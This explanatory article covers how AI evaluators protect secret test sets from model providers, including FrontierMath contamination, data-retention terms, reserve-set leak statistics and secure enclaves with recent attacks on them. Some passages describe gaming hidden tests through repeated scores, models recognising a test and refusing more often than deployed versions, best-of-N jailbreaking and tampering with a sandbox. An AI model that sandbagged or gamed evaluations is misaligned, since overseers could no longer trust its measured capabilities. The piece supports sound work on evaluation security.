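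The two accounts differ on some points. Besiroglu had described the held-out set as unseen by OpenAI and given the impression that it already existed. Epoch later wrote that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

People at OpenAI denied training on FrontierMath data or using it to guide the development of o1 or o3. Nothing Epoch has published contradicts this, but outsiders cannot check it. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems does not rule out tuning, since OpenAI could still have run many experimental models on them and kept whatever raised the score.

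A held-out set allows a partial check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised solutions should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Score where OpenAI has the solution | Score on the rest |
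|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is the opposite of what memorised solutions would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the other 20. But the check is weak because Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out solutions. The gap there would have to reach about 15 points to be significant, so a moderate advantage could go unnoticed.

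OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. If that figure covers the whole tier, memorisation alone can't explain it, because OpenAI had been given fewer than two thirds of the solutions.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath problems and received them under a contract, so this was not a leak from private tests. The failure was that contributors and the public wrongly believed the problems were secret from all AI companies.

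### Dangerous test content

Some tests have to stay secret because of what is in them. Bucknall and colleagues note that tests in fields such as cybersecurity can contain sensitive and potentially harmful information, and that a leak could threaten national security. A good question about making a weapon may reveal which step is hardest, and its answer key explains how to get past that step. A cyberattack prompt might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

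Even without the answer key, the provider may end up with the answers, because a helpful-only model may write them out. The provider's logs would then contain both the dangerous questions and working answers. If that material got into training data, it could also teach a later model the skill the test was meant to detect.

Sharing a test that contains dangerous information is risky because more people and systems then hold copies of it. This is true even if the provider has no interest in misusing a question about pathogens and has better security than the evaluator. The risk continues after the evaluator stops using the test. Epoch can publish some of its maths problems as examples, but an evaluator may never be able to publish a good question about weapons, so outsiders have less chance to judge the quality of the test.

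### Should providers see the tests?

Providers can reasonably object that secret tests may be faulty. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems contained errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. In June, it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. A provider whose model did badly on such a test would have good reason to ask for the questions.

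However, errors can go unnoticed even when the provider has seen the test. OpenAI had held most of FrontierMath's solutions for over a year when Epoch found the scale of the errors in its own review. Rajore and colleagues propose that an independent auditor check the quality of private benchmarks instead. Evaluators can also publish sample questions, as Epoch has done with twelve problems.

Scoring code is easier to share than questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a popular open-source scoring program marked only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions as correct, and they then worked with its developers to fix the fault. Outsiders could find the error because the code was public. An evaluator can publish its scoring code where the code doesn't contain answers or show a provider how to game the score.

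Providers can also say that they know best how to get good results from their models. A model's harness, the software that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests, can greatly affect those results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's reasoning test with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. An evaluator trying to measure the upper limit of a dangerous ability could underestimate it by a similar margin.

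But the provider can give this kind of help to the evaluator. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide on setting up its harness for outside assessors. A general guide may not be enough when a test involves an unusual kind of task, and the evaluator can then describe the task or supply a practice example.

METR's report also shows how a provider can scrutinise an evaluation without having the full test. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before METR published it, because METR had received sensitive information. A review like this lets the provider point out mistakes. It also gives the provider power over what the public learns, so a right to comment would better protect the evaluator's independence than a right to approve.

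Deciding what to share is hardest when a test finds a real danger. If the public version of a model gives useful help on 60 of the 500 prompts, the provider will want to see those 60 to fix the problem. But if it trains on all of them, the model may learn to refuse those 60 requests and little else. The evaluator can instead describe the kinds of request that got through, hand over a few examples and use the rest to check whether the fix works more widely. If the danger is serious and the examples aren't enough to fix it, the evaluator should hand over the rest and write new prompts.

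## Retention promises, reserved test sets and intermediaries

An evaluator that sends its prompts to a provider's API can protect them without special hardware. It can ask the provider for promises about how it will handle the text. It can also withhold part of the test from the API, look for signs of a leak afterwards, or use an intermediary that both sides trust.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider's computers still read the prompts. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request, that its staff can't review them, and that it won't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Automated safety systems still check each exchange as it happens. The one exception OpenAI names is for images that its systems flag as possible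 child sexual abuse material, which it keeps because the law requires it to report them.

Anthropic makes wider exceptions. Under its zero-retention agreements, it stores no inputs or outputs "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse", and it keeps the results of the classifiers that screen them. Some features also override the agreement. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them, and prompt caching, which speeds up repeated requests, leaves hashes (short codes calculated from the prompts) for a limited time. An evaluator would have to avoid these features.

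The misuse exception is a serious weakness for tests of dangerous capabilities, because it lets a provider keep the prompts its classifiers flag, such as the 500 on cyberattacks. Even if the provider keeps only the classifier results, it could learn roughly how many prompts about cyberattacks the evaluator sent.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew zero retention for its strongest models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps these models' prompts and outputs from 9 June onward for 30 days, because some attacks only become visible across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. The new rule soon interfered with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind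 the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, and that some evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts.

Business customers objected as well. Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement at the start of September, shortly after OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Both companies are now building systems that look for patterns across requests without giving their staff access to the text. In Anthropic's version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and the customer receives the alerts. OpenAI is testing a similar system, in which OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert.

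Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. Otherwise the standard terms still apply, including to Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. ARC Prize's *Results* now includes scores for Fable 5 on two versions of its test and for Fable 5.2 on all three. *Results* doesn't give the terms on which the tests were run, but ARC Prize's policy requires zero data retention from every provider, so ARC Prize presumably got it.

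Zero retention costs an evaluator very little. When the customer holds the logs, the main expense is the cloud provider's bill for storing and reading them. The larger drawback is weaker security, because a provider that keeps no prompts is less able to spot misuse.

### Limits on who may read the logs

If a provider insists on keeping logs, a contract can restrict who reads them and for what purpose. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models is a useful template. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days unless the system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

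An evaluator would want to add a ban on using the prompts for training or tuning, and a right to see the access log. Anthropic already offers some customers access logs and encryption keys that the customers manage. An access log could expose an employee who read the prompts out of curiosity. It would be less useful if the company itself decided to read them, because the company runs the log and chooses the reviewers.

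Contracts deter breaches mainly through the penalties that follow discovery. ARC Prize can remove a provider's results from its leaderboard, announce the removal publicly, and bar the provider from future tests. It also requires the commercial APIs on its verified leaderboard to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that companies with so many paying customers have good reason to build models that work well in general. That is plausible, but Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, which suggests that large companies care about rankings too.

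### What the EU Code requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains an explicit rule on evaluators' data. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. In their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they drafted it assuming that the relevant obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

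Appendix 3.4 sets out what a signatory has to give the people who evaluate its model:

- adequate access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests;
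- adequate computing power, staff and engineering support.

When deciding how much access is adequate, signatories have to consider the risks to the model's security and take suitable precautions.

Appendix 3.5 extends all of this to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must use in addition to their own teams. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep appropriate information security protocols, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. A separate rule governs their access and calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might access unreleased weights.

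A provider can do without external evaluators in two cases. In the first, its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that was on the market before the Code appeared or has already passed a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must show no other sign of greater danger. In the second, the provider searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Smaller companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help but get no exemption from this appendix.

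Signatories promise not to undermine an external evaluation by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This goes further than ordinary zero retention because it also covers analysis, such as a classifier screening a prompt. The more natural reading is that any storage or analysis without permission undermines the evaluation, though a provider might argue that routine screening doesn't and is therefore allowed.

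The rule also doesn't cover the lighter tests that a provider runs during development, because Appendix 3 governs only the full risk assessment that the provider carries out before putting a model on the market.

The public can't easily see how providers are applying these provisions in 2026, because signatories report to the AI Office, which has to respect commercial confidentiality. A rule like the 30-day retention rule could conflict with the provisions, because a signatory would need the evaluator's express permission to apply it to an evaluation under the Code. The signatory could make that permission a condition of access, and an evaluator with little bargaining power might agree.

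### What an evaluator can verify

An evaluator can't verify zero retention from outside, because the provider's server sends back the same reply whether it deletes a prompt or copies it. An auditor could inspect the provider's logging software and storage, but would learn only how they worked at the time of the inspection. Customer-held logs let the evaluator see who reads the copy in its own account, but the provider's server still has to decrypt every prompt first and could make another copy.

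The same goes for the promises in the EU Code. Unless a whistleblower or a lawsuit exposes a breach, the evaluator can at best detect one of its consequences, that a later model has learned from the test.

The easiest way to check whether a model has trained on a test is a canary string, a long random code that the evaluator puts in every file of the test. An honest provider can search its training data for the code and remove the files that contain it. If the provider doesn't, the model may learn the code, and the evaluator can prompt the model with the first few characters to see if it completes the rest. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly trained on a text that contained it. That text could be harmless, though, such as a web page that quotes the canary without the test.

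A model may have seen the code without being able to recite it. An evaluator who can get the model's probabilities for any chosen text can compare the true code with 999 random ones. A model that has never seen the true code would give it the highest probability only about once in 1,000 times. However, commercial APIs usually return probabilities only for text that the model has written.

Canaries work well for files that people share or publish but badly for prompts sent to an API. A canary in each of the 500 prompts would reveal the test to the provider, and perhaps to the model. If the evaluator leaves the canaries out, prompts that leak from the provider's logs will not have one.

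An evaluator could instead hide invented details in the prompts, such as a fictitious company that runs a particular type of server, and use different details for each provider. If a later model reproduced those details, they would show which provider the leak came from. If it didn't, that would prove little, because the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on up to ten copies of a test could reproduce almost none of it, and a provider could also remove or change the details before training.

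### ARC-AGI's three sets

ARC Prize protects its puzzles by dividing them into sets with different levels of exposure. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to providers' APIs when it tests leading models. It uses the private tasks to rank competition entries and gives only a few trusted parties access to them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private and private sets for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, contain 120 tasks each.

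ARC Prize therefore can't test providers' proprietary models on the set that providers never receive, at least as long as those models run only on the providers' computers. It accepts that the semi-private set may leak somewhat over time. It demands zero data retention, releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, and tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have been exposed too.

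This signal has weaknesses. The gap also narrows when models solve nearly everything in both sets, and ten models on ARC Prize's list all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The gap can also reflect a difference in difficulty, since the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize therefore accepts differences of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3 when it checks open-source entries.

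### How large a gap reveals a leak

An evaluator can make a cleaner comparison with a reserve set of items that no model has yet processed. Suppose the evaluator writes 1,000 cyberattack prompts and splits them randomly into two sets of 500. It uses the first set for a year of tests through the API and holds the second in reserve. It then gives a new model both sets. If nothing has leaked, the two scores should differ only by chance.

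To find out how large a chance difference can be, suppose the model's true score is 70%. Each set's score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The variances of two independent scores add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.9 points.

About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so a gap below about 5.7 points is not significant at the 95% level.

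The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Shuffling leaves only chance differences in difficulty, which the standard error already allows for. If the evaluator writes the reserve set later and happens to make it six points harder, an honest provider will appear to have cheated. The evaluator can correct for this by running an open model on both sets, using its own machines so that the prompts can't leak to the provider, and subtracting that model's gap. But the open model's score also contains chance error, which could raise the standard error to about 4.1 points.

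The table shows how the result depends on the number of items. The last column assumes that the model always gets memorised items right and scores 70% on the others, so memorising a share f of the exposed items raises the model's score on them by 30 × f percentage points.

| Exposed items | Reserve items | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap | Share of exposed items memorised to produce it |
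|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 5.9 points | 11.6 points | 39% |
| 500 | 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 33% |
| 500 | 500 | 2.9 points | 5.7 points | 19% |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 points | 2.0 points | 7% |

With 500 items in each set, a model could memorise 95 of the exposed ones and the evaluator would detect the memorisation only about half the time, because chance would otherwise push the observed gap below 5.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluator needs a true gap of about 8.1 points, or about 135 memorised items.

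A provider that wants to hide a danger is easier to catch in this example. If the model gives useful help on 70% of the prompts and the provider trains it to refuse some of the exposed ones, each of those refusals lowers the expected score more than twice as much as a memorised answer raises it. Training the model to refuse about 41 prompts would be enough for a gap of 5.7 points.

By the same arithmetic, ARC Prize's 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 may be too tight. On 120 tasks, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.2 points, before allowing for any error in the public score. Nearly half of honest entries at that level would fail the check, unless ARC Prize has matched the two sets so closely for difficulty that the error is much smaller. The error also shrinks as scores approach 100%.

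A significant gap doesn't prove cheating. An evaluator who tests 20 honest models should expect about one false alarm. When prompts have leaked, the gap doesn't show whether the provider trained on them deliberately or by accident.

### Using up the reserve and rotating items

Running the reserve set through a provider's API exposes the items to that provider, so the set gives a clean comparison only once per provider. The evaluator could divide 500 reserve items into five lots of 100 and make five checks, but each check would then detect only gaps of about 9.8 points or more. It makes sense to save the reserve for important decisions, such as the final test before a release. The main drawback is having to write hundreds of good items that will mostly sit unused.

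An evaluator can spread this cost out by rotating its prompts. It might replace 100 of its 500 prompts in each round, so that no prompt is used for more than five rounds, and keep the other 400 so that successive rounds are comparable. If a model does worse on the new prompts than on the old ones, the old ones may have leaked or the new ones may be harder. To tell which, the evaluator again needs a model that can't have seen either set.

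Evaluators can publish retired test items unless the items are dangerous. They can also publish cryptographic hashes of the answers, which can let others check results without an open answer key.

A test can also lose its usefulness without any leak. The best ARC-AGI-3 score on ARC Prize's list rose from 7.78% in early July 2026 to 99.95% by the start of September. ARC Prize's roughly yearly schedule would leave it for months with a test on which scores can barely rise.

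### Tuning to a test through its scores

Singh and colleagues studied the simplest way to exploit the scores on a hidden test, which is to choose the best of several versions, but combining the information from each score is far more powerful.

Suppose a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a provider's model does no better than chance on them. The provider builds 100 versions, each of which answers by an arbitrary rule, such as whether the question has an odd or even number of letters. By luck, some will score 52% and others 48%. The provider reverses every rule that scored below 50%, so a rule that scored 48% now scores 52%. The rules then average about 51.8%. Finally, the provider builds a model that answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 rules.

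If the rules are unrelated to each other, the final model will get about 64% of the hidden test right, but still only 50% of any other questions. The extra 14 points come entirely from the 100 scores. The provider only needed to know whether each version scored above or below 50%, so reporting "pass" or "fail" instead of a percentage doesn't necessarily help. Limiting the number of reports does help, because with ten scores the trick would produce only about 54%. A fresh reserve set would also expose the trick, since the final model would score 14 points lower on it.

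Real developers change the training data or the settings and keep what raises the score, and many of these changes are genuine improvements. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, then found that they tripled when the model could retain its reasoning and compress long conversations. Those settings are useful for many long tasks, but the episode shows how naturally a published score leads to a round of changes. After enough rounds, it is hard to separate general progress from fitting to the test.

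ARC Prize therefore warns providers that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. It still publishes many scores for a single model. For example, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives separate results for several levels of reasoning effort, each with two harnesses. Cost limits this somewhat, since the runs at medium effort and above cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 each, well over the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's policy. However, a hundred runs of 500 short prompts would cost far less.

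Knowing a test's format can also help. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, almost four times the previous best in ARC Prize's list. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, because the format had become public before Anthropic developed the model. On a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5. This is weak evidence, as The Decoder recognises. Training on similar puzzles would not require a leak, and a reserve set in the same format wouldn't reveal it, because the scores on both sets would rise together.

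### A neutral intermediary

Bucknall and colleagues suggest bringing in a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and tells each side only what that side needs to know. If the intermediary forwards the 500 prompts to the provider's API, the provider still receives them all, though it may not know whose they are. If the provider instead sends the weights to the intermediary, neither side sees the other's secrets. But the intermediary then holds both the weights and the prompts, so it becomes an attractive target for thieves and needs security as good as the provider's.

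A more modest arrangement would leave the model with the provider and let the intermediary inspect the provider's systems during the test. The intermediary could check that the logging software discards the prompts and that the provider is running the agreed model. It could also read the evaluator's prompt log and assure the provider that the evaluator is not misusing the model.

ARC Prize does something similar for selected open-source entries to its leaderboard. It reviews the code to make sure the program doesn't log sensitive information or contact unknown services, then swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the program itself. This is possible because entrants have to publish their full solutions. For a proprietary model, the provider would have to show its code to the intermediary in confidence.

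Providers may resist because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, they would have to give up some control over the evaluation. The intermediary also has to be impartial, which is difficult if it takes money from a provider or hopes to get more work from one. It would need technical staff who understand both the model and the tests, and such people are likely to have worked for one side or the other.

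If a secret leaked, the provider and the evaluator might blame each other, with no way to tell whether the intermediary was responsible. The evaluator could at least give the intermediary a copy of the prompts containing invented details found in no other copy, so that any leaked text could be traced to the copy it came from.

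## How a secure enclave hides the model and the tests

A neutral intermediary has to see both sides' secrets to keep them apart, but a secure enclave is meant to do this without anyone seeing them. Trask and colleagues describe two ways a dishonest operator of an ordinary server could cheat its customers. It could read whatever they process there, which encrypted memory is supposed to prevent. It could also run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Attestation, a signed hardware report of which software the enclave has loaded, is supposed to expose such a switch.

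Most enclaves for AI are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one server can run many of them under a control program called the hypervisor. On chips with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can start and stop a confidential virtual machine but shouldn't be able to read its memory. Intel's SGX protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines.

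### From the chip's keys to the release of data

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. This check stops working if the secret numbers leak or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates.

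The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

A large language model also needs GPUs, the chips that do most of its arithmetic. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protected area to them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. It encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and the GPU supplies its own attestation report. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but that its successor, the B100, encrypts both. Frontier models are too large for one GPU, and newer systems still have a gap when several GPUs work together. According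 to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), customers can't yet verify the software that manages the switches between the GPUs.

As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The hash changes if the layer's code does. The layers form a chain:

m_k = H(m_(k−1), layer_k)

Here H is the hash function, m_0 is a fixed starting value, and m_k is the running result after layer k. For a toy example of why the chain is useful, suppose each layer's code is a single number x, H(m, x) is the remainder when 31m + x is divided by 101, and m_0 = 0.

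| Layer | Code | Running hash | Running hash if the kernel's code is 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Operating system kernel | 42 | 64 | 65 |
| Container runtime | 8 | 73 | 3 |
| Evaluation software | 30 | 71 | 22 |

Changing the kernel changes every later value, so checking the last value checks the whole chain. It would be easy to find altered software with the same toy hash, but nobody knows a practical way to do that for the hash functions in real use.

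The chip then signs a report that contains the measurements. An operator could start the right software once, save the report and present it after loading something else. Each party therefore sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and accepts only a report that includes it. The enclave also creates a temporary key pair at startup and puts the public key in the report. The parties use that key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

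A correct hash is useful only if the parties know which software produces it. Reproducible builds solve this because anyone who compiles the public source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator without the skills to do this can rely on somebody else's build, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Trask and colleagues concede that their own system fell short here, because the builds of Google's enclave operating system use private signing keys that outsiders don't have.

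Each party releases its data only if the certificates, the nonce and every measurement are right.

These measurements are taken as the software loads, so they would not change if an administrator later logged in and altered a program. The trusted software stack, meaning everything from the firmware to the evaluation program, therefore has to disable remote login, the keyboard and the screen, and restrict outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. That would require software that keeps taking measurements after launch.

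### Why two users need more than one user does

In a double-blind evaluation, the provider and the evaluator each bring code into the enclave, so each has to guard against the other's code. A bank that rents an enclave only has to guard against the operator, because the bank writes or chooses all the software inside.

Suppose the provider's code for running the model also copies every prompt into a file and sends the file to the provider. The enclave would run this code as written, and the attestation report would accurately include its hash, but the provider would still have all 500 of the evaluator's cyberattack prompts.

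Both parties therefore have to approve the code before it runs. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the "millionaires' problem", in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They can load an enclave with a short public program that takes in two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each person reads the program, checks the hash and then sends in their balance.

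Both sides can approve the program because it contains no secrets. But a provider's code reveals the model's architecture, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the test is meant to detect. If the program included such code, each side would have to approve code that the other won't show it.

### Redacted code and the allowlist

Trask and colleagues propose an answer that relies on secret programs being built from ordinary parts. A model's architecture may be confidential, but its code is a long series of calls to public functions that add or multiply arrays of numbers. The provider keeps secret how it combines those functions.

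The provider can black out the confidential lines of its code, while a checking tool inside the enclave confirms that those lines call only functions on an agreed allowlist. None of these functions can use the network or write data where it could leave the enclave. For example, the evaluator might see code that loads the weights, splits a prompt into tokens, runs a hidden block and returns a reply, along with confirmation that the hidden block performs only arithmetic operations from the allowlist. The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way.

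The checking tool has to be part of the attested software, or the confirmation can't be trusted. The list also has to be written carefully, because machine learning libraries contain functions that save files as well as functions that multiply matrices. A provider that has written its own fast versions of standard operations has to replace them with public ones or ask the evaluator to trust them. In the Gemini pilot, replacing them was too much work.

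### What can still get out

The allowlist prevents hidden code from sending a message directly, but the code's results, running time and failures can each still carry information.

Results are the easiest to limit. Suppose the provider receives only a count of how many of the 500 prompts the model gave useful help on. The count has 501 possible values, so it carries about nine bits of information. A dishonest provider could write hidden code that refuses or complies depending on what the prompts contain, so that the count identifies one word from a list of about 500, but this would ruin the model's score. If the provider receives a pass or fail for each prompt, it could learn up to 500 bits, or about 55 such words, per run. If it receives the replies, the model can repeat the prompts in them, so the replies should go only to the evaluator.

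The weights need a similar limit. If the evaluator's hidden code could read them, a one-megabyte results file could hold 500,000 weights at two bytes each. An evaluation that needs only text can avoid this problem by allowing the evaluator's code only to send prompts to the model and collect its replies.

Hidden code can also leak information through how long the run takes. It has no network access, but it can lengthen the run by doing extra arithmetic whenever a prompt mentions a hospital. If the code can add up to 500 seconds, and the provider can see to the nearest second when the run ends, the delay can carry another nine bits. Releasing the results at a time fixed in advance removes this signal, at least for a provider that can't watch the machine.

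Error messages can leak confidential data, because a crashing program often prints the data it was working on. The enclave should replace every error with one fixed message. Someone could still write code that crashes only if the hidden data meets a certain condition, so a crash would reveal that it does. The parties should therefore also limit how often they restart a failed run.

An operator can learn much more by watching which parts of memory the enclave uses. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in tables. The tables are encrypted, but the hypervisor can see roughly where in memory each lookup goes. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, used these locations to reconstruct other people's prompts on Intel TDX, after learning the tables' layout with prompts of their own. Lee, Wang and colleagues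 (2026), in *OTRO*, report that the reconstructions were over 90% similar to the originals. The attack needed control of the host software but no access to the hardware.

Oblivious RAM is a defence that hides which table entry a program reads, but a standard version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and roughly tripled the average wait for a reply to begin. Lee and colleagues removed the extra wait for prompts of the size that commercial services handle. An evaluator could accept even the slow version, because nobody is waiting for replies to the 500 test prompts. Prompt lengths stay visible, so the evaluator should pad short ones.

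Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), the company's reply to the attack, points out that careful software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks. AMD's *TDXRay* treats the techniques as known behaviour outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. Intel's advice assumes that whoever writes the software wants to keep the data secret. But in a double-blind evaluation, the provider writes the code that handles the prompts. If the provider also operates the server, its hidden code could deliberately read different parts of memory depending on the prompt, and its hypervisor could observe which parts were read. The allowlist wouldn't stop this, because every calculation reads memory.

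Finally, the allowlist doesn't make hidden code honest. The code could recognise the test and refuse more often than the version customers get.

### A double-blind run from agreement to shutdown

The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out has seven steps. For the cyberattack test, it might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What the provider sees | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
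| 1. Agreement | The parties settle the model version, the form of the results and who gets them | The subject and size of the test | The model's name and how to send it prompts |
| 2. Launch | One party rents and starts the enclave | The public software stack | The public software stack |
| 3. Verification | Each party sends a nonce and checks the signed report | Measurements and firmware versions | Measurements and firmware versions |
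| 4. Rehearsal (optional) | The parties exchange mock versions so that their code fits together | Fake prompts in the right format | A fake model that accepts prompts |
| 5. Upload | The provider sends weights and code, and the evaluator sends prompts and code | Its own material | Its own material |
| 6. Review | Each party reads the other's redacted code and approves or rejects it | The evaluator's visible code and the result of the allowlist check | The provider's visible code and the result of the allowlist check |
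| 7. Run and shutdown | The enclave runs the test, releases the results and shuts down | One count, or nothing | The replies or the scores |

The enclave runs nothing until both parties have approved. The party that launched it can switch it off but, according to Trask and colleagues, has no other special privilege. This is true of the software, but a party that launches the enclave on its own hardware also has physical access to the machine.

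The operator sees encrypted traffic, the size and timing of messages, and whatever the memory patterns reveal. The memory key no longer exists after shutdown, so a copy of the encrypted memory should be useless.

An evaluator can simplify step 6 by collecting the replies and scoring them on its own computers. The answer key and scoring code never enter the enclave, so only the provider has code to hide. The provider has to let the evaluator hold all the replies, as it does in any API test.

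### Who still has to be trustworthy

Both parties have to trust the chip maker, which issues the certificates and writes the lowest layers of software, the processor's microcode and security firmware. This code is closed, and nobody outside the company can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable for two reasons. The closed code is the same for every customer, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. The firmware's version number is also bound into the key that signs the report, so a verifier can reject a machine with outdated firmware.

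But firmware can also be faulty by accident. According to Google's review of TDX 1.5, earlier reviews by Google and Microsoft, each working with Intel, found several vulnerabilities. The protection against outdated versions has also failed on one generation of chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with that secret should be able to sign a report for firmware that the machine isn't running.

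The parties also have to trust the operator and the chip maker not to collude. Trask and colleagues present this as the main assumption, because reading the data or faking the results would require the two to work together. The assumption is reasonable, since a chip maker caught helping one customer spy on another would lose its other customers. But it protects the parties only if the operator can't break in alone, and researchers have now shown several ways an operator can.

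### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Several of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer. These attacks exploit two weaknesses in how servers encrypt memory. First, the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an eavesdropper can learn to recognise particular values. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers, which avoided the problem but could protect only 512 megabytes instead of a terabyte. Second, the processor can't check whether memory holds the latest value or an older one.

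The table lists the main attacks. DDR4 is the older type of server memory and DDR5 the current one.

| Attack | Made public | Systems | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to the motherboard and a device costing under €50 | Ability to read and change SGX memory |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access and a device costing up to about $1,000 | A way to recognise encrypted values and get at attestation keys |
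| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the host software and $159 in parts | Memory of a TDX virtual machine, and forged TDX reports |
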